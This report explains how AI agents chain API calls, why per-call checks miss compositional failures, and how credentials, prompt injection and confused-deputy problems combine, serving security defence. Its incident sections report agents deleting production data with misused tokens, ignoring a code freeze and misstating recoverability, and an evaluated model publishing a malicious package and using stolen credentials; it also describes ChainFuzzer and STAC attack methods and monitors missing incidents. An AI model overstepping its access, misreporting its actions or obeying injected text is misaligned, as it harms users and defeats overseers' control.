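# How AI agents chain actions across systems, and why API security becomes part of identity security

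## How an agent strings API calls together, and which credentials it uses

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools (outside functions) to call, and in what order, to reach a goal that a person has set. A tool may read a file, query a database, send an email or start another agent. Most tools use an API (application programming interface), which lets one program request data or actions from another. The tool calls an agent makes during one task form a chain, which often crosses several systems run by different teams or companies.

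Companies have long protected their APIs by checking which program sent each request and whether that program is allowed to make it. This works well when someone has read the program's code and knows what it will do next. An agent's next step depends on what a model produces at that moment, so knowing the caller's identity is much less useful for predicting its behaviour. API security therefore depends on questions that identity teams used to handle, such as whose authority a program is acting on and for what job. The number of agent tools is also growing fast. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, cites a count of 177,436 tools in public repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026.

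### One request, step by step

*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) opens with an everyday office task. Someone asks an agent for an executive summary. The agent has to read a salary spreadsheet, fetch industry benchmarks from the web, summarise the two together and email the result to a distribution list.

The software around the model, usually called the host or runtime, first sends the model a block of text called the context, which contains the request, the operator's standing instructions and each available tool's name, purpose and arguments. The model only produces text and cannot open a file or reach a network itself. When its text has the form of a tool call (here, "read_file" with the path of the spreadsheet), the host treats it as a proposal to act.

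The host then sends the call to the file service with a credential, which is data that shows who is calling. The service authenticates the caller (establishes its identity), then authorizes the call (decides whether that identity may read the file). If the service allows the call, it returns the spreadsheet's contents and the host adds them to the context. The host sends the longer context back to the model, which proposes the next call, and the loop repeats until the model produces a final answer instead of a call.

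The model receives instructions and data through the same channel. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) describes how, at each step, the agent gives the model the entire context, including untrusted material, and interprets the most likely continuation as the next action. A sentence from a stranger's web page reaches the model in much the same form as a sentence from the employee who set the task.

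Surapani and colleagues argue that the model only proposes an API call, and that another component must establish who is behind the proposal, decide whether to allow it, enforce the decision and keep a record. Many agents lack such a component. According to *Prompt Flow Integrity*, they run by default with full access to all their tools and data and can call any tool at any time.

Many hosts reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. A provider puts an MCP server in front of a service. The server lists its tools, the host loads their descriptions into the model's context, and calls then go through the server. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes MCP as a single interface for finding, authenticating and invoking tools, so developers don't need a separate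 connector for every service. It also means that an agent can gain new abilities without any change to its code, when someone connects another server or a server's tool list changes.

### What a reviewer can read beforehand

An ordinary integration calls the same kinds of API as an agent, but its developer writes the calls and their order into the code. If a nightly job copies headcount figures from the payroll system to the finance system, a colleague can read the code before release, see that the figures go to one internal address, and approve it. The job will then do the same thing every night. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* contrasts conventional software, which typically follows a path its developers laid down, with agents, which interpret new information, choose among tools and may take steps the developers never anticipated.

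A colleague reviewing an agent can read its standing instructions, list of tools and permissions, but not the order of its API calls, which has not been decided yet. As Jiang and colleagues observe, the order depends on the wording of the request, the documents the agent retrieves and what each tool returns, so an unsafe combination of calls often comes to light only while the agent is working. A developer can make the sequence reviewable in advance by fixing it in code and leaving the model to write the summary. But the program then loses the ability to handle requests its developer did not foresee, which is the main reason for using an agent.

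### Four permitted calls and a leak

Here is the salary task again, call by call, with the check that each one meets.

| Call | What the check covers | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| read_file, on the salary spreadsheet | May this agent read this file? | Yes, the task requires it |
| fetch_url, on a page of industry benchmarks | May it open public web pages? | Yes |
| summarize, on both texts | May it use this tool? | Yes |
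| send_email, to the distribution list | May it write to this list? | Yes |

Salary data that should have stayed inside the company has gone out in an email, even though every tool worked correctly and every check returned the right result for what it covered.

It is hard to say which call should have been refused. The agent cannot do the task without reading the spreadsheet. When it sends the message, the check covers only a permitted recipient and newly written text that carries no mark of the spreadsheet. A filter that searches outgoing mail for salary figures would catch a copied column, but it would miss a sentence stating that the company pays its engineers well below the market, which reveals much the same thing. The important fact is that the text derives from the spreadsheet, and a per-call check does not take this into account because it decides on each call without regard to earlier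 ones.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) formally defines this pattern. A chain is a sequence of calls a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, and Φ is the policy for the whole task, meaning what the user authorized. The failure is a chain that violates Φ even though every aᵢ passes its local check in the state in which the agent makes it. This cannot happen with a policy such as "Never email an outside address", which checks on single calls can fully enforce. "Salary data must not leave the company" applies to a sequence of calls, so a local check can enforce it only if the state it consults records where each piece of text came from. Pandey and colleagues do not claim that the underlying idea is new, since computer scientists have known for decades that a system built from secure parts may not be secure.

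This problem has different names in different papers. Jiang and colleagues use "permission laundering" for data that regains access to a forbidden destination by passing through a few harmless transformations. Chu uses "semantic privilege escalation" for any series of authorized calls whose joint effect exceeds the intended authorization. Pandey and colleagues use "compositional authorization failure", which they extend to pairs of runs that are each faultless on their own. In this report, "compositional failure" means a chain in which every call passes its own check but the combined result breaks a policy.

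Microsoft's guidance for companies that deploy agents describes an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection may look low-risk, but together they let the agent correlate data across all four systems and take actions that nobody approved as a whole.

### Counting the chains

Checking every combination of tools in advance for bad ones quickly becomes impractical, even with a modest catalogue. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) uses 32 tools: ten common company services, such as file readers and database engines, and 22 tools that mirror those of a working coding agent. If no tool repeats, 32 tools give 992 ordered pairs and 29,760 ordered triples. A reviewer who spent one minute on each triple would need 496 hours. For chains of four steps, like the salary chain, the count is 863,040.

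Most of these sequences are pointless or harmless, and it makes sense to review them in groups. The same paper assigns the 32 tools to 16 security policies, which leaves only 240 ordered pairs of different policies, few enough that a team could review them in a week. But grouping discards the details that determine whether a sequence is harmful. "Read a file, then send an email" describes both the salary leak and emailing the canteen menu to staff, so a rule that bans or allows the pair treats both the same way.

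The problem grows with the size of the catalogue. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) ran this kind of coarse test on skills, which are add-on packages that extend what an agent can do, and found that 47,075 of 211,575 pairs of individually safe skills matched at least one forbidden pattern. The paper cautions that not all of these pairs are necessarily exploitable. Many match simply because skills that read files and skills that use the network are both common, so someone would still have to identify the dangerous pairs.

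All of these counts leave out the arguments passed to each tool. An email tool accepts any recipient and any text, and a database tool accepts any query that its account may run. With arguments included, the possible chains can't all be listed and reviewed, so security has to rely on checks made while the agent works. Those checks depend on the credential sent with each call.

### Keys, service accounts, tokens and scopes

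The simplest credential is an API key, a long secret string that a program sends with each request. Anyone who holds the key can use it. Surapani and colleagues point out that the receiving service cannot tell whether a request came from the intended agent, came from a hijacked one, or was induced by an attacker. A key usually gives access to a whole account or service, and it works until someone revokes it.

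A service account is a type of non-human identity, an account that belongs to software instead of a person. Administrators give it permissions much as they would give them to an employee. This works well for the nightly headcount job, because the administrator can grant access to only the one table it needs. For an agent, the administrator has to guess which systems future requests will involve. Granting too little access leaves the agent unable to finish its work, so administrators tend to grant broad access. SC Media, a trade publication, gives the example of an agent that processes an expense report, calls a payment API and updates an inventory, all with the same fixed credential. Afterwards the log shows that the agent's service account called the expenses API, but not whose expense report prompted the call.

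An access token improves on an API key because it is narrower, and it suits software that works on a person's behalf. Under OAuth 2.0, the standard that most large services use, the owner of some data approves a program's request, and a separate authorization server issues the program a token. The token normally expires, and it lists the operations it permits, called scopes. A program with the scope "files.read" can read files but not delete them.

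Limiting the token's scopes to the task would not have stopped the salary email, because the task required one scope for reading files and another for sending mail, and the agent used both as issued. Surapani and colleagues note that such scopes do not specify the task's purpose, the permitted recipients, the relevant documents, the number of calls or when the job is done. The person who set the task did not specify those limits either. They asked the agent to summarise the report and send it, and the model inferred the operations. Engineers are working on tokens that carry more information about the task, which is part of the case for narrowing an agent's permissions at each step.

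Whatever type of credential an agent uses, it can act with the authority of the user who set the task or with its own. Services treat its calls as the user's in the first case, while in the second it has the same permissions no matter who is asking. Either choice can give too much access. Suppose a personnel director may open the salary file and an intern may not. If the agent uses its own account, and that account can read the file, the intern can learn the contents by asking the agent. If the agent uses the authority of whoever is asking, the intern can't get the salaries from it, but an agent working for the director can reach everything her token covers, most of which is irrelevant to the task.

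Real deployments often mix the two. Microsoft reports that teams consistently fail to say clearly which authority an agent is using, and that this becomes apparent after an incident, when the logs show which tool ran but not who authorized the action or under what role. The problem is worse when agents hand work to other agents. Surapani and colleagues describe a main agent that passes part of a task to a second agent, which calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user.

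### The confused deputy

The intern who gets at the salary file through an agent is exploiting a weakness that is older than the web. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story from about 1977, when he was at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on its own use in a system directory, so the engineers had given it permission to write to any file there. The same directory held the company's billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and named it as the file for the debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

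Hardy considers several possible causes and rules out most of them. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong when the engineers granted the extra right. He concludes that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and its own licence over the directory, and had no way to specify which one to use for a given file. A confused deputy is a program that somebody leads into using its authority on behalf of a person who lacks that authority.

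Tymshare first tried to fix the problem by adding a system call that let a program switch between its two roles. This soon proved inadequate because some programs needed more than two. Hardy came to favour capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. With this approach, the customer would have had to supply a capability for the output file, and he had none for the billing records.

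An agent with its own account is in the same position as the compiler, and in one respect a worse one. The compiler served two parties and accepted a file name from one of them, whereas an agent takes in text from everyone whose documents, messages and web pages enter its context. Any of that text can influence its next call.

### An injected instruction, a shortcut or a mistake

In a prompt injection, an agent follows instructions contained in text it reads. The attacker doesn't need access to the conversation between user and agent, only a way to put text where the agent will read it. *ToolFence* (2026) describes two cases. In the first, a user asks for a summary, and a message in the material leads the agent to make extra calls that serve the message's author. A defence can spot this fairly easily because a summary doesn't require those tools. In the second, the task requires reading a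 file and making a payment, and a message from elsewhere tells the agent to use a different account. The agent still calls the expected payment tool, and only an argument has changed. Surapani and colleagues class prompt injection as a form of the confused deputy problem, in which outside content uses the user's authority. Chu surveyed 116 papers and traces every tool-layer attack in them to one design fault: tool results enter the model's context without a label showing how far to trust them. Chu classified the attacks alone, but the finding is consistent with how the agent loop works.

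An agent can misuse its access without an attacker. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) reports a case from a competitive multi-agent setting with no adversary, in which an agent exceeded the scope of its delegated task through an action it was authorized to take. The model itself chose this shortcut, and the monitor on the delegation did not detect it. One case in one setting shows that such misuse happens, but not how often.

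An agent can also cause harm by mistake. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that, while automating a repair, changes or deletes something it should have left alone. *Agentic tool misuse and exploitation*, a training page from the security company Snyk, lists ambiguous instructions and flawed planning alongside prompt injection as causes of harm that an agent does entirely within its permissions.

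The salary email could happen in any of these three ways. A hidden instruction on the benchmarks page could cause the agent to send the summary to an extra address. The model could be unable to access the approved pay statistics and open the raw spreadsheet instead to finish the summary. Or it could pick a distribution list that happens to include outside consultants. The services would receive much the same calls in each case, so an investigator with only their logs would struggle to tell which had happened.

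Why an agent exceeds its privileges matters a good deal when choosing a defence. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) explicitly assumes that agents do so only when hostile input prompts them to. This makes the attacks easier to list but leaves out the intern's innocent question, the shortcut and the wrong mailing list. Filtering hostile text does nothing about these cases. A control that examines the call itself, or the data inside it, can work whatever the cause.

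## Recorded failures, from single over-broad credentials to chains of allowed calls

Some agents do damage because one of their credentials allows too much. An agent can also do damage with only the permissions its task requires, as in the salary email. For any recorded failure, it helps to ask whether the damage would still have happened if every credential had carried only the permissions its job needed. If not, the cause was an over-broad credential, and the obvious repair is to narrow it. Otherwise, someone has to find a way to check the combination of calls.

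A single over-broad credential caused most of the incidents that people have described in any detail. The evidence about chains of allowed calls comes largely from researchers who set out to find them.

### A database deleted through Railway's API

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. It kept its production database, which those companies depended on, with the cloud hosting company Railway. On 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* listing, a coding agent deleted that database with a single API call. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

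Both companies published accounts. Crane, the founder of Railway's customer PocketOS, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* about 30 hours after the deletion, before he knew whether he would get the data back. Railway published Abdelwahab's post-mortem, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, after the recovery. The two accounts agree on the sequence of events but disagree about Railway's tokens.

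The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Without asking anyone, it set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage where a database keeps its files. It searched for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token so that Railway's command-line tool could add and remove custom domains. The agent used the token to delete the volume through Railway's API. The deletion took nine seconds, and the volume turned out to hold the production data.

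| Step | What the access was for | The check it passed | What would have stopped it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent opens a file containing a Railway token | Working on PocketOS's code | The agent could read the file, and neither account mentions a restriction | Keeping long-lived tokens out of files the agent can open |
| It presents the token to Railway's API | Adding and removing custom domains | The token was genuine | A token that works only for domain changes |
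| It asks the API to delete a volume | Adding and removing custom domains | The token covered the whole account, including production | A token confined to staging, or a confirmation that only a person can give |
| The backups disappear with the volume | Adding and removing custom domains | No separate check | Backups that a volume deletion cannot reach |

Railway's API worked as designed. Abdelwahab explains that when an authenticated caller requests an operation, the API runs it. Build and release scripts have always relied on this, and the API handled the agent's request the same way.

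Crane complains that Railway's tokens cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource, and that every token is "effectively root", able to do anything. Abdelwahab contradicts him. According to the post-mortem, Railway issues tokens for an account, a workspace, or a project and even a single environment within it, and it also supports OAuth for outside applications. The token in this case had account-wide access, the broadest level. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's token-creation page did not make clear which level to choose, and that the easiest choice gave more access than the work required.

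Crane seems to have been wrong that no narrower token existed, but part of his complaint still holds. The levels that Abdelwahab lists mostly limit where a token works, and he mentions control over which operations it may perform only for OAuth. A token confined to staging would have failed against a production volume, but this token was meant for managing web addresses, and a company's public addresses usually belong to its production environment. A project token confined to production might still have been able to delete the volume, so a token limited to that job may not have been available.

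The two sides also describe the backups differently. Crane says they vanished with the volume because Railway stored them inside it, and he cites a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups off site whether or not a customer asks for them. Tom's Hardware, citing Crane's posts, reported that Railway had recovered the data by 27 April. Railway also changed its API to delay deletions by 48 hours, as the dashboard already did.

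The recovery did not undo that weekend's disruption. On Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and he published the reply as a confession. In it, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume. The reply also quotes a standing rule against running destructive commands in git, the program developers use to manage versions of their code, unless the user asks for them. A call to Railway's API isn't a git command, so the rule as quoted did not literally cover the deletion, though its purpose plainly did. The reply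 is useful evidence of the rules in the agent's context but weaker evidence of why the agent acted, since a model that can see a log of the deletion can write a plausible explanation whatever the actual cause.

By the test at the start of this section, the Railway deletion was a case of one over-broad credential. The agent had to read a file before it could call the API, so Pandey and colleagues' definition of compositional failure would arguably cover the incident too. But a token that could only change web addresses would have stopped the deletion at the API, without anyone having to examine the earlier steps.

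### Limits that existed only as instructions

In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a database belonging to a user, Jason Lemkin. Fortune (2025), citing Lemkin's posts, reported that this happened during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to production systems. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run unauthorized commands and ignored an instruction to wait for human approval. It also told him at first that he could not roll the database back.

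The freeze evidently did not remove the agent's ability to write to the database. According to ZITADEL's *AI agents don't need to break in. That's the real problem*, the agent had standing access to production, nothing enforced separation between production and development, and the agent wrongly said the data was unrecoverable. ZITADEL sells identity software and is developing a product for agents, so it has a commercial reason to present incidents as identity problems. That description fits this incident, because a credential without write access to production during the freeze would have prevented the deletion.

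ZITADEL gives another example from February 2026, in which a safety researcher asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to delete or archive. When the session grew long, the software summarised the earlier conversation to save space, a step known as compaction. The summary left out her instruction that the agent should only make suggestions, and the agent deleted hundreds of emails. Its access did not change during the session. Making suggestions requires only permission to read email, so a read-only token would have prevented the deletions even after the instruction was lost.

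Written instructions can fail as a safeguard in more than one way. A model can read a rule and disobey it, which seems to have happened with the freeze. In the inbox case, compaction had removed the rule from the text the model received, so better training at following instructions would not have helped. The mail service, by contrast, applies a token's scopes on every call, however long the session has run.

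ZITADEL describes a team that gave an agent a service account to create and manage users in its identity system. The agent deleted every user, including the administrator, so nobody could log in to repair the damage. ZITADEL does not name the team and offers no evidence beyond its own account, so this is better treated as an illustration. ZITADEL's remedy is that an agent authorized to create users should not be able to delete them. This is right if the agent's job was only to create users. If the job included removing people who had left, the agent needed permission to delete, and the useful limit would have been on how many accounts it could remove or on which ones.

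Fortune (2026) reports that Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to update a website when he realised that it was destroying the live version, including a database with years of course data. The agent was supposed to clean up duplicates, but a small setup mistake on a new laptop had caused the automation to misidentify what was real and what was safe to delete, and the agent removed the production system instead. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's cloud support team, and later wrote that he had over-relied on the agent by letting it make and execute the changes from start to finish.

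Cleaning up duplicates is impossible without permission to delete things. The harm came from using that one proper permission on the wrong object. A credential limited to the duplicates would have worked, but whoever issued it would have had to know which resources were the duplicates, and the setup mistake had obscured that. Narrowing a credential only helps if someone can correctly specify its limits, and here those limits would have been based on wrong information.

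### A published package and another company's credentials

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed a failure in which nobody had issued the crucial credentials to the agent. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which a Claude model had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve hidden information, an exercise known as capture the flag. The model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests.

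In one test, the model Claude Mythos 5 targeted the fictional company by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. The package stayed public for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to scan them for malware. The package sent back credentials from that system, and the model used them to get further into the security company's infrastructure. Anthropic says the model did not know this company existed when it uploaded the package.

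The model gained access in a different way at each stage. It registered its own account on PyPI after working around several obstacles, and the registry accepted its upload as it would any new user's. PyPI's security systems later removed the package automatically. Anthropic believes that the security company's scanner treated packages from the registry as safe to install. The company's other systems then accepted genuine credentials.

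As with the salary email, every check worked as designed. But emailing a summary to a permitted list is an acceptable action, and it became harmful only because of where the text came from. Publishing malware and using another company's credentials are forbidden in themselves, and the systems involved failed to recognise them in time. More restricted credentials on the scanner might have reduced the damage, but the security company had never dealt with the agent and had given it no permissions to narrow. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have occurred if the tests had been isolated from the internet as planned.

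In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models had been told that everything was simulated and wrote in their reasoning that they believed it. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and wrote that it should have avoided strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed. The Cursor agent's confession is hard to interpret for the same reason, but Anthropic was able to run experiments on its model.

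One of those experiments was resampling, which means restarting the model from a chosen point in the record, sometimes with edited evidence. Clearer evidence that the environment was real did not meaningfully change the model's actions, although the model acknowledged possible real-world harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another experiment, fresh copies of the model saw individual tool results without the preceding conversation and were much more likely to recognise that the results came from a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and had pursued the task recklessly.

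The models in these tests ran without the safeguards Anthropic ships with its released products. When Anthropic later tested safeguards on the records, the cyber classifiers from one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July. A new set of monitors that read the model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the package incident, because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A record of an agent's actions is therefore more dependable than its stated reasons, for both investigators and automated monitors.

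In both the Railway and PyPI cases, an agent met an obstacle, looked for another way to finish, and used a credential that someone had created for a different purpose. PocketOS could have prevented its loss by choosing or demanding a narrower token, but the security company had no such opportunity because its only contact with the agent was a package in a public registry.

### Searching code for dangerous combinations

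None of these incidents is a clear example of several proper permissions combining to cause harm, but researchers have looked for such combinations by testing agent software directly. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches an agent's tools for dangerous sequences and then tries to make the agent carry them out. In the paper's opening example, an agent looking for a patch for a software bug searches the web, downloads a file, saves it and runs it. Each step is a reasonable part of the task, but together they let a stranger's text run as a program on the user's system.

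ChainFuzzer works backwards from the end of the chain. It first looks for sinks, meaning calls that have an effect outside the agent, and considers five dangerous kinds: running a system command, executing code, making a network request, processing a template that can contain code, and querying a database. A tool counts as a sink only if its inputs can influence the dangerous operation, so a tool that always runs the same command does not qualify. ChainFuzzer then looks for other tools that could pass data to the sink, either directly or through a file or database that the sink reads later. A language model discards sequences that no realistic task would involve.

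For each remaining chain, ChainFuzzer writes a request intended to lead the agent through the chain's tools in order. If the agent takes another route, ChainFuzzer compares the record of tool calls with the intended chain, revises the request and tries again, until the agent follows the chain five times in a row. ChainFuzzer then introduces a harmful test input and checks for evidence that the input reached the dangerous operation or that the operation had the expected effect.

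Wu and colleagues ran ChainFuzzer on 20 open-source agent applications, each with at least 2,000 GitHub stars and the ability to use several tools. Together the applications had 998 tools, 199 of them sinks. ChainFuzzer found 2,388 candidate chains and wrote reliable requests for 2,213 of them. It confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications, and 302 of these (83%) needed more than one tool.

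The paper fairly concludes from the 83% figure that testing tools one at a time would miss most of the vulnerabilities it found. But some of those vulnerabilities are not compositional failures like the salary email. A tool that will request any network address it receives is badly designed, however the address arrives. Wu and colleagues recommend restricting such a tool to approved hosts, a per-call check that does not depend on earlier steps. The patch example is different because the agent may legitimately run scripts, so the risk depends on where this one came from. For cases like that, they recommend labels that record the origin of each value. The paper does not report how many of its 302 multi-tool vulnerabilities are of each kind.

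The 302 is also better understood as a count of ways to reach dangerous operations than of separate defects. Every confirmed vulnerability ends at a sink, and there are 365 vulnerabilities but only 199 sinks, so some tools must appear more than once. Repairing one of those tools might remove several entries from the list.

In 225 of the 365 cases, the harmful input came from the person using the agent, and in the other 140 it came from outside content such as a web page or a stored record.

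| Dangerous operation | Input from the user | Input from outside content | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running a system command | 82 | 39 | 121 |
| Making a network request | 44 | 53 | 97 |
| Executing code | 53 | 26 | 79 |
| Querying a database | 29 | 16 | 45 |
| Processing a template | 17 | 6 | 23 |

How serious the cases in the user column are depends on where the agent runs. Someone who persuades an agent on their own laptop to run a command gains nothing, because they could have typed the command themselves. If the agent runs on a company's servers and serves many customers, the same request may give one customer access to the company's systems. Wu and colleagues have hosted agents like this in mind. The column for outside content is closer to prompt injection, and it is larger than the user column only for network requests. Wu and colleagues attribute this to agents often taking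 addresses from the pages they read.

On a sample of 200 chains, ChainFuzzer's initial requests led the agent through the intended sequence 27% of the time, and its revised requests did so 95% of the time. On a sample of 100 confirmed vulnerabilities, the harmful test input took effect in 91 of 500 attempts when unaltered and in 443 of 500 when ChainFuzzer varied its form. Some of the difference arose because the model refused input that looked obviously malicious. A confirmed vulnerability therefore means that a persistent tester can trigger the failure reliably, but it does not show how often an ordinary user would trigger it by accident.

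Even with that persistence, the whole study took only 68 hours of running time on one computer, or about three and a half hours per application, and the first vulnerability appeared in under 20 minutes on average. This makes it practical for developers to test their own software before release. It also puts developers who don't at risk, because attackers have access to the same open-source code.

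All 20 applications ran with one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which newer models have since replaced. A newer model might refuse more of the test inputs, but it might also follow long chains more reliably, which would make some vulnerabilities easier to reach. Changing the model would not remove the paths between tools, because they are in the applications' code. Wu and colleagues recommend putting defences at the tools because the wording of a prompt is not a reliable control once data passes from one tool to another. They acknowledge that the results also depend on where an application runs, since a network request cannot do harm if the company's network blocks it.

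### Requests that look harmless one at a time

Researchers have also tested whether a model will notice that a series of innocuous requests adds up to something harmful. In Li and colleagues' study, Sequential Tool Attack Chaining (STAC), the attacker spreads a harmful goal over several turns of a conversation. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* summarises the results. Each prompt had a harmfulness rating below 2%, yet the complete sequences succeeded more than 90% of the time across eight models from four model families. The strongest defence tested reduced this by only 28.8%. More than 60% of the attacks would still have succeeded, whether that figure means percentage points or a share of the original rate.

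STAC is closer than ChainFuzzer to the pattern of the salary email, because the danger lies in the sequence and a filter that reads one prompt at a time finds almost nothing to block. ChainFuzzer looks for tools that will do something dangerous with whatever input they receive, so a developer can often fix the tool. In STAC, the weakness is in the model, which fails to connect the present request with the earlier ones even though all of them are in its context. The salary agent also had context that the services it called lacked, since it had read the spreadsheet and had access to the contents of the summary.

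The 90% success rate comes from sequences that researchers designed to succeed, with the attacker in control of the conversation. It does not estimate how often ordinary tasks, such as an employee asking for a summary, end in a leak. A company can use it to judge the risk of giving an agent to people who may be hostile and relying on screening their messages one by one.

Rates like this can also change quickly from one model to the next. When Anthropic recreated its package incident as a simulated test, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two later models were willing about 30% of the time. Anthropic warns that uncertainty about the test makes the 30% hard to interpret, and breaking out of an exercise is a different behaviour from going along with a user's gradual requests. Still, such a large drop between models released close together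 is a reason not to apply STAC's figures to models Li and colleagues did not test.

### How often agents fail like this

Reports of individual incidents prove that a kind of failure can happen and often explain how, but they don't show how often it happens. The Decoder's *METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior* mentions the largest collection of incidents among these sources. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including by gaining extra privileges and fabricating results. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for the report. The 44 incidents rule out a single freak event, but a failure rate can't be calculated without the number of tasks the agents performed.

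Published incidents are also a skewed selection. The deletions at PocketOS, Replit and Grigorev's website were obvious within minutes, and the victims had every reason to tell people. A salary figure sent to the wrong mailing list may never be noticed. The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July affected three organisations, and the two it had reached had not noticed anything. Over-broad credentials may dominate the public record partly because the accidents they cause are easier to notice than those caused by harmful combinations of proper permissions.

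Anthropic's review, unusually, gives a total. By July it had examined 141,006 test runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and found unauthorized access to real systems in six, or about one in 23,500. The models in these tests had instructions to attack something and ran without their usual safeguards, so the rate is weak evidence about how an office assistant would behave. The count was also too low, because the search had missed a set of runs with internet access that contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, of which 9.2 million showed enough sign of internet access to need a closer look, and found nothing else of similar severity. Anthropic missed an incident on its first search despite having complete records of its own agents, so a company that has only the logs of the services its agents call will probably miss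 more.

Tests on code measure how common the opportunity for failure is. ChainFuzzer found at least one vulnerability in 19 of 20 popular applications, so developers of similar software should assume theirs has some too. The researchers chose open-source projects, partly for their popularity, so the results are weaker evidence about closed-source commercial agents. ChainFuzzer also couldn't detect a failure like the salary email, because sending a message to a permitted list is not among the five operations it looks for. Its results therefore can't show how common leaks through proper permissions are.

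Security vendors can measure how much access working agents hold, which case reports and code tests don't reveal. By scanning customers' systems, a vendor can count the tokens that never expire, the permissions nobody uses and the agents that share an account. These counts describe only the vendor's own customers, who may have bought the product because they already had a problem, and the vendor profits if the numbers are alarming. The counts also measure access rather than harm. PocketOS's token could delete the company's database from the day Crane created it. A scan at any time after that would have flagged the token, but would not have shown whether or when an agent would use it.

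## The case for giving every agent an identity and narrowing its grant at each step

Microsoft, the identity company Okta and writers for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, argue that protecting APIs is now largely a matter of managing identities. The recorded incidents are a good starting point for this argument, because most of the damage followed from one credential that allowed more than its job required. Kolhe (2026), in *Identity and Authorization*, states the view most strongly: "Agent security is identity and authorization security. There is no other kind." Kolhe leads Okta's AI agent security business, and Microsoft also sells identity software, so both companies gain if customers agree.

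The argument starts from the fact that an API can identify its caller only by the credential. For a long time, an application's screens also limited what people did with their credentials. An agent bypasses those screens by calling the API directly, so tokens and policies have to set the limits instead.

### A valid credential, whoever sends it

An API accepts a valid credential from anyone who holds it, so attackers now use agents to look for leaked ones. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers searching public GitHub code for OAuth application secrets, which programs use like passwords to get access tokens from an authorization server. The attackers used ARTEX, an open-source penetration-testing framework whose agents plan and carry out an attack once a person sets the goal. With a working secret, the agents could sign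 in as the application and do anything it was allowed to do in the organisation it served.

In one case an agent began copying data out of Azure Key Vault, where Microsoft's customers store passwords and keys, five minutes after it started searching GitHub. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026), a batch of its requests to the vault failed because they used the wrong API version, and about 28 seconds later the agent succeeded with the right one. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) reports that the five-minute figure comes from a single observed case and is not an average. Help Net Security attributes the case to software called ARTEX, while Cybersecurity360's *Artex* reports that Microsoft attributed it only to agentic software in general.

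Whichever program it was, it did not need a flaw in any API. The sign-in was valid, and the vault released data to an application that had permission to read it. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) quotes Microsoft's researchers as saying that ARTEX "does not introduce new attack techniques". Agents shorten the time between a leak and its first use. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, counted 28.65 million new leaked secrets in public GitHub code during 2025. It also retested the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

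These findings support the identity view, though they concern ordinary applications whose secrets leaked, and the agents belonged to the attackers. Giving each of the victim's own agents an identity would not have helped. Short-lived access tokens would not have been enough either, because anyone who holds the application's secret can request a new token when the old one expires. A better fix is to avoid having a secret that can leak. Infobae reports that Microsoft recommends managed identities, which let an application authenticate without its developers storing a credential in the code. For applications that can't switch, Microsoft recommends renewing secrets, limiting their lifetime and granting fewer permissions.

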